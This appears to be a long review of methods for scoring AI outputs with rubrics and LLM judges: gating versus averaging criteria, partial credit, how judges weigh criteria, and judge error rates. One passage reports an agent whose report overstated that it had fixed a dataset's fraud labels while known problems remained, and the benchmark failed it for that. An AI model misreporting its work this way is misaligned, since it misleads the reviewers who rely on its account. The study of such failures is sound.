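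More than half of the gating criteria test something other than whether the code works. Honest reporting is the most likely to block a pass, since 66 of its 90 criteria are gating. In one task, agents had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it opened its report by saying it had fixed the labels when known problems remained, so it failed. If the criteria had been averaged, the extra repairs could have made up for the overstatement. Heiner and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that one overstated claim in a colleague's report makes a reviewer doubt the rest.

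But their rule sets no standard for the other criteria. An attempt could miss every major criterion and still pass, although by definition missing even one may ruin the work. A mixed rule that required a minimum average score as well as passing the gates would prevent this. The benchmark does compute a severity-weighted score that credits partial progress, but the leaderboard shows only the pass rate.

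In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) let the judge decide how severe an error is. In their benchmark, a model writes the steps for reaching each of 7,000 practical goals taken from web pages. The judge compares these steps with a reference procedure, and the model's answer fails if it contains even one critical failure, such as an omission, contradiction or vague instruction serious enough to prevent someone from reaching the goal.

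For example, when the goal is to sell a share in a co-owned apartment, a model's answer omits the 30 days that the seller must wait for the co-owners to decide whether to buy the share. This omission is a critical failure. A different gift message is not a critical failure when the goal is to make a flowerpot as a gift.

This approach can catch serious errors that no rubric author thought to list. But judges may disagree about which errors are serious, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this judgment is subjective. In sudo L7, each task's author decides in advance what counts as serious.

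*Mind2Web 2* (2025) combines gates and averages within a single rubric. Its 130 tasks require agents to search the web and write an answer with sources. Each rubric is a tree. At the ends of its branches are yes/no checks, 34 on average, and every higher node, or "parent", gets its score from the "children" below it. The authors mark each child as critical or non-critical, and the parent's score follows from three rules:

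1. If any critical child scores below 1, the parent scores 0.
2. If every critical child scores 1, the parent gets the average score of its non-critical children.
3. If every critical child scores 1 and there are no non-critical children, the parent scores 1.

One task requires five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is a critical criterion, and each of the five pieces is a non-critical one. An answer with four suitable pieces scores 0.8 if it keeps to the budget and 0 if it does not. Keeping to the budget adds nothing to the score, so an answer with no suitable furniture also scores 0.

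All of the wardrobe's own conditions are critical, so failing any one gives the wardrobe a score of 0 but takes only 0.2 off the task score. A failed critical condition can therefore reduce the whole answer's score to 0 if it is near the top of the tree, but only its own branch's score if it is further down.

### When the ranking depends on the measure

Partial and full scores often rank systems in the same order, as they do for the eight agents on APEX-Agents. The table shows three pairs of systems whose order differs between the two scores. Two pairs are from benchmarks described above, and the third is from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a separate implementation of Harvey's test.

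| Source | System | Partial score | Full passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% |
| Vals AI | Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% |
| *Mind2Web 2* | Perplexity Deep Research | 42% | 15% |
| *Mind2Web 2* | Grok DeepSearch | 40% | 18% |
| Artificial Analysis | Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 8.9% |
| Artificial Analysis | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% |

The first two reversals may be noise. Wonder Full and Muse Ember differ by four passes out of 240, counting each judge's decision on each task separately. The two search systems differ by about as much as repeated runs of the same system do.

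The third is much larger, probably because of the penalty for hallucinations. Artificial Analysis checks every document against the client's files and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria among the top 15 systems but came tenth. It averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, while Astra for Law 6.2 averaged 0.03.

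In Harvey's earlier studies, hallucinations strongly affected which documents legal professionals preferred. A rubric is poorly suited to catching hallucinations because rubric writers can list the facts a document must contain, but not every false statement it might add. Without the extra check, a document could meet all 60 criteria and still mislead the client.

Changing the list of criteria can also change how systems rank. Koc and colleagues compared five harnesses, the programs through which a model reads files and takes actions. When they removed the criteria on sources and out-of-date information, the harness Codex moved from fourth place to first, but the top four had been within 0.2 percentage points of one another, so a small change in scores was enough to reorder them.

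### Should unfinished work earn credit?

Grupen and colleagues give no partial credit. They argue that a report that lists eight of ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price, force lawyers to redo the analysis or come to light after the sale.

This is a good reason to fail a report that misses a major risk, but a weaker reason to fail one that misses any of about 60 criteria, since Harvey's rubrics also cover matters such as formatting. Severity labels like those in sudo L7 would fit the argument better. Bob Ambrogi, writing on the legal technology site LawSites, points out that Harvey competes in the market it is measuring and that its staff decided what counts as good legal work. He does not think this makes the benchmark unreliable, but advises lawyers to keep it in mind.

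Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, object that gates can erase real progress. They test agents on 120 PowerPoint tasks. In one, an agent adds the circle that the user asked for but puts it in the wrong place and does not update a related diagram. The rule in *Mind2Web 2* would give this attempt 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. Gandhi and colleagues use a different formula for a parent with both kinds of children:

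score = max(0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N))

C is the average score on critical criteria, and N is the average on non-critical ones. An attempt that meets two of three critical criteria and half of the non-critical ones gets 0.67 − 0.15 = 0.52.

Under this formula, non-critical criteria can only lower the score, so attractive formatting never makes up for missing content. But meeting some critical criteria can now make up for missing others, so "critical" means little more than carrying more weight. With ten critical criteria, missing one lowers the score by 0.1, while failing all the non-critical criteria lowers it by 0.3. Whenever there are at least four critical criteria, an attempt that misses one but is otherwise perfect outscores an attempt that meets them all but fails every non-critical criterion.

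Harvey wants to know whether a lawyer can rely on a finished document, while Gandhi and colleagues want to measure how far today's agents get. A pass rate is of little use for measuring that when most agents fail. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported that 13 of the first 28 models passed no tasks, so the pass rate could not distinguish between those 13.

Partial scores are harder to get right. To test their rubrics, Gandhi and colleagues asked people to attempt 30 tasks to four intended levels of completion, then checked whether each score fell in the expected range. It did for all the attempts with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones, but for only 44% of those with some progress, which should have scored below 0.5, and 62% of those with significant progress. The scores still tracked the intended levels fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so they are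 more useful for comparing agents than for estimating what fraction of a task is done.

Many benchmarks now report both an average score and the share of tasks completed. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the agents that used PowerPoint's ordinary interface, averaged 0.57 and completed 45% of tasks, which means much of its score came from finished work. An agent with the same average but no finished tasks would be much less useful to someone who wants to delegate the job.

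Artificial Analysis also reports how often a document misses at most one or at most two criteria. Both measures use Kohli and Jedidi's counting rule, with the required number set one or two below the total. The rule separates near misses from broad failures, but it still counts an overlooked risk that could stop the sale the same as a formatting error.

None of these figures measures how much work the recipient of the output still has to do. A lawyer can correct a heading in seconds, but may have to reread every contract to discover that the output omits a risk. Koc and colleagues suggest a more direct test: independent reviewers would judge each submission as a whole and note what needed checking or correcting to make it usable.

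## How does a judge weigh criteria when it gives one overall score?

When an LLM judge gives a single overall score, no explicit formula shows how it combined the criteria, unlike in most of the benchmarks described above. The score still reflects some trade-off between them, such as how far a kind tone makes up for a missing ambulance referral. To estimate this trade-off, researchers also ask the judge to score each criterion, then check how well those scores predict the overall one.

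### Do criterion scores predict the overall verdict?

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's answer. Their judges compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. To this they fitted a regression,

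overall = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₅x₅ + error

where the x's are the criterion scores and the β's are the weights the judge seems to use. A second version added squares and products of the scores, to detect rules such as style counting for more when an answer is correct. The table shows how much of the variance in overall verdicts neither version explains. "With reasoning" means that the judge writes out a chain of thought before answering.

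| Judge | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not follow their rubrics. But their prompt told the judge to think about how to weight the criteria for each task, and a judge that did so would use different weights on different questions. Suppose a judge scores half the questions on correctness alone and the other half on style alone, and the two scores are uncorrelated. A single regression across all the questions would explain only half the variance in the judge's overall scores, even though it followed a clear rule on each question.

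Missing data also contributed to the gap. When DeepSeek-R1-32B judged without reasoning, the software couldn't read about 13% to 17% of its scores and recorded them as "no preference". For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 0.06%. The missing scores make the worst judge look somewhat worse than it was, but they are too few to explain a gap of 90%.

The benchmark's final ranking hides the problem. Arena-Hard Auto turns thousands of verdicts into one rating per model, and the criteria explain 99.8% of the variance in those ratings. Feuer and colleagues warn that the ranking therefore looks more certain than the verdicts justify. Part of the fit is probably automatic, because a regression with five predictors will almost always fit closely when there are only about a dozen models.

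### When separate criteria merge

The scores for different criteria were also hard to tell apart. In one set of comparisons, averaged over the four judges, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. If a judge's scores for criteria such as style and correctness nearly always rise and fall together, a rubric with five criteria gives little more information than a single score.

A halo effect, in which the judge's general impression of an answer influences every score, could cause these high correlations. But some answers are better in every way. The models compared ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, so even a perfect judge would probably give highly correlated scores.

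*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) separates halo from real differences between essays as causes of correlated trait scores. It removes the part of each score that the essay's overall quality explains, then measures how strongly the remainders correlate. Before this step, the correlations between traits were 0.48 to 0.79 for the LLM judges and 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human raters. Afterwards, the average for the 12 judges was 0.26, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. Human raters had almost no halo on one set of essays (0.00 to 0.07) and about 0.26 on another. So the average judge had about as much halo as the human raters of the second set, and most of the raw correlation came from real differences between essays.

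*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives the judge one criterion at a time in its main tests to limit halo effects. *Autorubric* also presents criteria one at a time by default. When Feuer and colleagues tried judging each criterion separately, the absolute scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same.

Their two main findings are hard to reconcile if both describe single comparisons. In the example of the judge that switches between correctness and style, if the two scores had a correlation of 0.93, one regression would explain about 97% of the variance, because the judge's choice of score would hardly matter. Changing weights could not then explain why so much variance is left unexplained. Either most of that variance comes from noise and considerations outside the rubric, or the 0.93 mainly reflects differences between whole models and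 the scores on single answers are less correlated.

### A good prediction without a rule

Bhat and Varma found much closer fits in *What makes the whole?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested four models with three prompts on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. Criterion scores explained 75.5% to 93.4% of the variance in the overall score.

Yet the weights implied by those fits did not resemble people's. Bhat and Varma ranked the criteria by how much each seemed to influence the judge, and again for human raters, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The values ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. Without ties, a τ of 0.20 means the judge and the human raters ordered 60% of pairs of criteria the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance.

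Other tests with texts made worse on one chosen trait showed that an overall score can be easy to reconstruct from the criterion scores without being sensitive to a change in the trait itself.

A judge's overall score can be predictable from its criterion scores even if the judge never combined them. Suppose a judge forms one general impression of a reply and reports it six times with a little random variation, as five criterion scores and an overall score. If all six scores have a correlation of 0.93 with one another, a regression on the five criterion scores explains about 92% of the variance in the overall score. Any one criterion alone explains 86%, so very different weights fit almost equally well, and which criterion seems most important depends on chance. If the reply's style gets worse but the general impression doesn't change, the overall score doesn't change either.

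A judge with no rule for combining criteria can therefore produce a high R², and one that uses a different rule for each question can produce a low R². The two studies also gave their judges different tasks. In Bhat and Varma's tests, the structure of the rubric explained 38% of the variation in how judges combined criteria, while the choice of model explained 2%. Much of the contrast with Arena-Hard Auto may therefore come from the rubrics and prompts.

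Researchers can learn more about how a judge weighs criteria by varying the inputs. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Gemini 2.0 scored how well candidates with different attributes matched a job brief, and a weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variance. A skill only distantly related to the required one lowered a candidate's score by 0.7 points, and a close substitute lowered it by 0.3. Within the range of these profiles, the judge's unwritten rule was close to compensatory. As with human judgments, though, a weighted sum can fit well even when the real rule includes cut-offs.

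### Each judge has its own weights

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether judges disagree because they see different qualities in an answer or because they weight the same qualities differently. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge chose the better answer overall and, in separate calls, said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity or humour.

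Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. On one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which was better. All 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful.

Agreement was below the average on some of the attributes that matter most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so some of their disputes were about the facts.

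Judges also differ in how they weigh criteria. Cao and colleagues fitted a set of weights to each judge's overall choices, and the weights predicted about 82% of those choices. A given judge's weights were nearly the same when fitted to different halves of the data, but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A hospital that replaced one judge with another could therefore change how much empathy counts without editing its rubric.

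### Comparisons with no winner

No judge can apply a rubric's trade-offs correctly if the rubric does not contain any. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. One answer names two options and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. The rubric has four yes/no criteria, and each answer meets two:

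| Criterion | Longer answer | Shorter answer | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting and loses by the same margin under the second. If the rubric gives no weights, a judge that picks a winner has added its own trade-off between the criteria. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge does not state the trade-off.

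Their basic test is the strict Pareto rule, under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on a different criterion, the criteria conflict and the judge should decline to choose.

A rubric's author can settle some conflicts by setting limits on the weights. An answer then wins if it has the higher weighted total under every permitted weighting. For example, reply A outscores reply B only when emergency referral is weighted below 0.30. If the author allows referral weights from 0.2 to 0.4, neither reply wins. If the author requires a weight of at least 0.35, reply B wins.

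To test how judges weigh criteria, Pan and colleagues generated 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Software checked every answer for correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word, so the right verdict on each criterion was certain. The criteria conflicted in 1,345 pairs.

When asked only which answer was better overall, six open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters chose a winner in 97% to 100% of a subset of 849 conflicts, although the prompt allowed a tie. This is unsurprising, since the prompt asked for an overall judgment and left no room to explain it.

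In a stricter test, the models received a list showing which answer was better on each criterion, instead of the answers themselves. The prompt stated the Pareto rule and forbade weights, priorities and majority votes. All six models correctly judged every pair in which the criteria did not conflict, but they still chose winners in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. Many choices depended on which answer came first. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, that answer was better on more criteria. The models had used the majority vote that the prompt forbade. With equal weights on yes/no criteria, a majority vote is the same as an average, and it would favour reply A.

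Stronger models can follow a rule for trade-offs when the prompt gives them one. With reasoning switched on, three open models broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. GPT-6.1 Sol, reading the answers themselves, never broke it in 400 judgments. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption it had added.

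When a rule doesn't settle a comparison, a developer still has to pick one of the two models. This may happen less often than these artificial pairs suggest. In HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI systems on four criteria and overall, the Pareto rule settled 78% of 30,425 comparisons. When it named a winner and the person had a preference, the person preferred the other system only 0.9% of the time. Requiring every weight to lie between 0.2 and 0.4 settled another 756 comparisons, with 3.9% disagreement.

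In all 756 of those cases, three criteria favoured one system and the fourth favoured the other. In 238 of them, the fourth was trust, ethics and safety. Allowing that criterion a weight of up to 0.55 left those 238 undecided but still settled the other 518. This protects safety more than an average does, but it does not give safety a veto, which Pan and colleagues note needs a separate rule.

### Does a rule outside the judge agree better with people?

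Cao and colleagues tested this by keeping each judge's attribute comparisons and replacing its weights. For each of 17 datasets, they fitted new weights to the dataset's labels of which answer was better. In nine of the datasets, those labels are people's preferences. On pairs not used for fitting, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% for the judges' own overall choices to 72.0% with the new weights. Agreement improved for all 21 judges. Without one dataset, in which differences in style made the labels easy to predict, the average gain was 4.0 points.

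Cao and colleagues put a rubric naming the six most influential attributes in the prompt and let each judge combine them. Agreement with the labels rose, but for three of the four judges it rose less than when the researchers combined the same attributes using fitted weights. One judge's choices moved closer to the labels even though its implied weights moved further from those that best fit the labels. Naming criteria in a prompt therefore doesn't necessarily control how much each one counts.

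Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found much smaller effects. They kept the verdicts on every criterion fixed and compared four ways of adding them up. The first used importance ratings from a language model as weights. The others arranged the criteria in a hierarchy, adjusted the weights with a published formula, or did both. With two judges, the preferred answer got the higher sum in 71.3% to 73.3% of pairs, and no alternative beat the first method by more than 0.3 percentage points.

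These results are compatible with the gains in *JudgeProfile*. Cao and colleagues compared a fitted sum with the judge's own choice, while Qian and colleagues compared one sum with another. Also, a higher score on a rubric's criterion already indicates a better answer, and Dawes found that exact weights matter little under that condition. An attribute such as length can count for or against an answer. Longer answers tended to win in one of Cao and colleagues' datasets and lose in another, so the fitted weights had to capture the sign of the effect as well as its size.

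Qian and colleagues conclude that the final aggregation strategy adds little once each criterion has been judged. Their evidence supports this only for weights and hierarchies, because all four methods they tested are weighted sums. They tested no floor, gate or veto as a scoring rule. While building rubrics, they did use a power mean at p = −8, which is close to a minimum, to help choose between sets of criteria. That formula would give reply A, which has 0.1 on referral, a score of 0.12.

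*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) also uses a weighted sum. To set the weights, it asks a model which criterion in each pair is more important for the user's request, and repeats the comparisons if the answers are too inconsistent. A rubric with 14 criteria requires at least 91 comparisons. People can inspect these weights before using them, but knowing that one criterion is more important than another does not establish how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

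*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) includes rules that prevent a high score on one criterion from making up for a low score on another. A language model first turns the rubric into a small program, without access to any reply. The judge then scores each criterion, and the program combines the scores in a fixed order. It might average accuracy and completeness, then cap the result if the reply is unsafe. Other rules can remove a score or veto the reply.

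The table shows how often each of three methods exactly matched the dataset's score from 1 to 5, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The last two columns use the same criterion scores.

| Dataset | Judge's overall score | Weighted average | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGGen | 41.0% | 41.9% | 44.5% |
| UltraFeedback (TruthfulQA questions) | 43.0% | 44.3% | 50.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 35.8% | 40.5% | 43.8% |
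| SummEval (relevance) | 24.1% | 33.0% | 33.3% |

The weighted average beat the judge's overall score on every dataset, and the program beat the weighted average. But the program's largest gain, on UltraFeedback, may be weak evidence of how people score, because Cao and colleagues list that dataset's labels as AI-generated. On HelpSteer2, which has human labels, the program matched more of the human scores exactly, but the weighted average was more often within one point (82.4% against 80.8%).

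The gains also don't show that gates help, because the program rounds its final result to a whole number, and the rounding method could affect how often scores match exactly. Chen and colleagues say they cannot trace the gains to any one operation. With GLM-4.7 as the judge, their full method produced slightly fewer exact matches than a standard prompt that asks for one score (36.1% against 37.1%).

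Agreement on ordinary answers is a weak test of a veto. If averaging misses a severe failure in 1% of pairs, a veto that corrects all of these errors raises agreement by only one percentage point.

A written rule also needs good criteria. On six sets of test questions, Qian and colleagues compared the judge's direct choice with a weighted sum over a rubric a model wrote from the question alone. The sum did better on three sets and worse on three. With rubrics they had built and checked more carefully, the sum did better on all six.

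Who scores the criteria can matter more than the choice between these rules. Pan and colleagues applied the Pareto rule to MultiPref, in which four people compared each pair of answers overall and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The rule contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of the other three people.

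An LLM judge applies a rule for combining criteria to its own criterion scores, which can differ from people's. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 23 pairs of answers where the criteria conflicted and all four people agreed on which criteria favoured each answer. Its instructions were to apply the Pareto rule, under which it should decline to choose when criteria conflict. It still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Each time, it had applied the rule correctly, but its own criterion scores showed no conflict.

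## How often does an AI judge get a single criterion wrong?

Researchers have measured error rates of about 5% to 30% when LLM judges check yes/no criteria. The rates vary partly because researchers check the judges' verdicts in different ways. Some construct the answers being judged, so they know which criteria each one meets. Others compare the judge's verdicts with those of one expert or the majority of several, and experts make mistakes too.

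### Answers with a known truth

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question has a checklist of ten statements, and each answer contains a random selection of them. Zhu replaced about two-thirds of the omitted statements with similar sentences that do not meet the criterion. In one answer about refrigerators, for example, evaporation releases heat into the interior instead of absorbing it. Zhu therefore knows the right verdict on every criterion without asking a human grader.

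The judge, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, gave usable verdicts on 180 answers. It was wrong on 85 of 1,800 verdicts, or 4.72%. It accepted 84 of the missing statements (10.4%) and rejected one of those present (0.1%). In the refrigerator answer, it correctly identified that the heat was flowing the wrong way, but it wrongly marked the answer as mentioning an expansion valve.

An AI judge would probably make more errors with a realistic rubric. Zhu's answers repeat the checklist statements word for word, so the judge mostly has to find a matching sentence, while a real reply can meet a criterion in many ways. The 4.72% error rate also leaves out the 30 answers without usable verdicts. If all the verdicts for those answers counted as errors, the rate would be 18.3%.

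Five of the 130 checklist statements accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so an evaluator could start by rewriting those five.

### Why the direction of the errors matters

A judge's overall error rate depends on what share of the criteria the answers meet. With the rates Zhu measured, Haiku would be wrong on about 1% of verdicts if the answers met 90% of their criteria, and on about 9% if they met 10%. It would look more accurate when grading a strong system than a weak one, although it would be no better at detecting unmet criteria.

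*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses balanced accuracy on its 2,458 human-labelled verdicts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything gets 50%, however good the answers are. But a very lenient judge and a very strict one can have the same balanced accuracy, and when a criterion requires an emergency referral, the lenient one is far more dangerous.

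*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a judge's design can affect its leniency. In this benchmark, agents carry out tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as booking a restaurant. Four annotators graded 1,094 criteria across 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, with one annotator per run. The paper compares their grades with those from two versions of an LLM judge. One version reads the whole run, while the other looks at each step separately and counts a criterion as met if any step seems to meet it.

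The step-by-step version was more lenient than the whole-run version. It credited 188 criteria that the annotators had marked as unmet, while the whole-run version credited 79. It gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from the annotators. It accepted a criterion if any one step seemed to meet it, so every step was another chance for a false accept. The agent took about 34 steps per task. If the judge had a 2% chance of wrongly accepting an unmet criterion at each step, and the steps were independent, it would accept about half of all unmet criteria by the end.

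The whole-run version of the judge wrongly accepted 22% of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 9% of the met ones. The counts were still similar, at 79 false accepts and 69 false rejects, because the annotators marked only a third of the criteria as unmet. Jang and colleagues conclude from the similar counts that this version has no strong bias, although the counts show only that the average score is about right.

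Judges can also be too strict. When Jang and colleagues asked six models whether each run had completed its task, GPT-5.4 made one false accept and 27 false rejects. It agreed with the annotators less than the other models did, including the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge grading answers to questions about legislation sometimes marked an answer wrong when human raters considered it correct but not specific enough.

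The table shows the error rates in both directions. The last row is for whole answers, not single criteria.

| Judge | Compared with | All errors | Unmet but accepted | Met but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Zhu) | built-in truth | 5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Whole-run judge (Jang and colleagues) | one annotator per run | 14% | 22% | 9% |
| Step-by-step judge (Jang and colleagues) | one annotator per run | 19% | 52% | about 3% |
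| Legal judge (*Beyond Case Law*) | human raters | 12% | 3% | 15% |

### Comparing a judge with experts

Heiner and colleagues had software engineers grade attempts at coding tasks like those in sudo L7. On five tasks, a second engineer graded the same attempts without seeing the first engineer's labels. Gemini 4 Argon agreed with the first engineer on 85% of 293 verdicts, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each agreed on 86%. The second engineer agreed with the first on 85%.

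Some of the disagreements could be the engineer's mistakes, so the models were not necessarily wrong 15% of the time. Suppose two graders give yes/no verdicts and make mistakes independently and equally often. If they disagree on 15% of verdicts, their error rate e satisfies 2e(1 − e) = 0.15, so each is wrong about 8% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the true rate is higher, because a shared mistake counts as agreement.

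The study's design may have increased the engineers' agreement with the models and with each other, because when all three models gave the same verdict, both engineers saw it before confirming or overturning it. The study also does not test GPT-6 Sol, the model that grades the benchmark. Models with similar agreement on criteria could still differ in how often they agreed with the first engineer about which of two attempts was better. Gemini 4 Argon agreed on 14 of 15 pairs and GPT-6 Astra on 9, although 15 pairs are too few to compare the models precisely.

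In a larger comparison, Rao and Callison-Burch checked Gemini-3-Flash against teaching assistants' grades on 819 yes/no verdicts from chemistry examinations. It matched 78.0% of them, or 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. An older, smaller model that other researchers had trained on the teaching assistants' grades reached 86.8%. Noise in the grades therefore cannot explain all of Gemini's disagreements, though the trained model may have learned grading habits that the criteria do not mention.

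*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three LLM judges with nine expert annotators on long research reports. It measured agreement with macro F1, which weights each possible verdict equally, so a judge cannot score well by always giving the most common one. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 for met/not met verdicts, and 0.53 to 0.57 when judges could also answer "partially satisfied". Part of the difference is automatic, because merging two of the three levels removes every disagreement between them.

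The judges and annotators disagreed less on mandatory criteria, which an answer must meet to be adequate, than on optional ones. That is encouraging for evaluations that fail an answer for missing a mandatory criterion. But Sharma and colleagues report only a lower proportion of mismatches, and they mention adjusting for the number of criteria only when comparing categories such as references and synthesis. The result may therefore partly reflect how many criteria are mandatory.

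### Reliability statistics that do not measure the judge

Expert labels are expensive, so some evaluators use reliability statistics from educational testing that do not need them. One of these, KR-20, measures whether answers that meet one criterion also tend to meet the others:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²)

K is the number of criteria, p is the share of answers that the judge marks as meeting a given criterion, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the criteria are unrelated, their separate variances add up to s², so KR-20 is zero.

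Zhu calculated KR-20 twice for the same 180 answers and got 0.522 with Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 with the true ones. The 0.52 therefore doesn't measure the judge's reliability, since a perfect judge would get the same value. The formula has no term for the judge. With the true verdicts, the variances of the ten criteria add up to about 2.47 and the variance of the total scores is about 4.67, which gives 0.52 without any judging errors.

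In Zhu's simulations, a judge with an error rate of 4.72% could get almost any KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. KR-20 was lowest when every answer had the same chance of meeting each criterion, and highest when the answers varied widely in quality. The effects of errors on KR-20 can also offset one another. Haiku's errors would have lowered it to about 0.47 if they had been independent, but they tended to occur in the same answers, which made the criteria look more closely related and raised it back to 0.52.

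Feuer and colleagues used Cronbach's α, which extends KR-20 to graded scores, to compare their four judges on Arena-Hard Auto. Zhu accepts that using the same benchmark for every judge removes the effect of the answers. But the judge with the highest α may not be the most accurate, because clustered errors can raise α.

Zhu found similar problems with two other statistics. The dependability index, which is based on squared distances from the pass mark, gave a perfect judge only 0.54 to 0.68. Livingston and Lewis's estimate of classification accuracy gave it 0.75 to 0.85. Their method treats the ten criteria as a sample from a larger set, and counts an error if a different sample would have changed the result. That is useful for an examination with new questions every year, but not for checking whether a judge applied a fixed rubric correctly.

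Zhu therefore recommends labelling at least some of the answers and reporting false accepts and false rejects for each criterion. Without labels, an evaluator can reword the judge's instructions and see how much the verdicts change, but this doesn't show whether the verdicts are right.

### Random errors, leniency and shared mistakes

Sending a judge the same request twice shows how much of its error is random. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeated the requests for 106 outputs, using three judges that each read the whole rubric at once. The second run changed 13.8% of GPT-5.6 Luna's verdicts, 12.1% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's and 7.4% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Many of these verdicts were on graded scales, where a verdict can shift between neighbouring levels. On yes/no criteria for chemistry answers, only 4% to 5% changed.

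Most of the errors on those chemistry answers were consistent between runs. The three judges disagreed with the teaching assistants' grades on 19% to 23% of verdicts. When two runs conflict on a yes/no criterion, one of them matches the grade, so a 5% change between runs accounts for only about 2.5 percentage points of the error. The judges would make the remaining errors in both runs. The same study tested Perplexity's Decider, which returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. It gave identical verdicts on every repeated request, yet it also disagreed with about 20% of the teaching assistants' grades.

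Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote can therefore remove only part of the error. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on a set of synthetic chatbot conversations. Voting raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points.

Voting also does not remove consistent leniency. An evaluator who has measured the leniency can correct an average score for it. For example, Haiku credited Zhu's answers with an average of 0.46 too many criteria per answer, so the evaluator could subtract 0.46 from the mean total. But this would not show which of Haiku's "met" verdicts were among the roughly 8% that were wrong. The correction also may not carry over to another task, since a judge that is lenient on one kind of answer can be strict on another.

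Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several as judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* looked at 84 graded verdicts on which Jev, a model of the same type as the Decider, was wrong and most confident. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been 50.3%, given how often each judge made the same mistake on other outputs. These are extreme cases, but across all of Jev's errors, the judges still gave its answer 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected by chance, depending on the dataset. No panel of judges was significantly more accurate than its best member.

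Some of these shared mistakes may really be problems with the labels or criteria. On most of the graded datasets, Jev and the LLM judges gave lower scores than the human raters. The raters may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions did not mention.

### Does judging each criterion separately help?

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend judging each criterion in a separate request, which makes the judge less likely to confuse two criteria and prevents it from seeing its other verdicts. But the judge still reads the whole reply each time, so a warm tone could affect its verdict on accuracy. Separate requests also don't make a lenient judge stricter or a vague criterion clearer.

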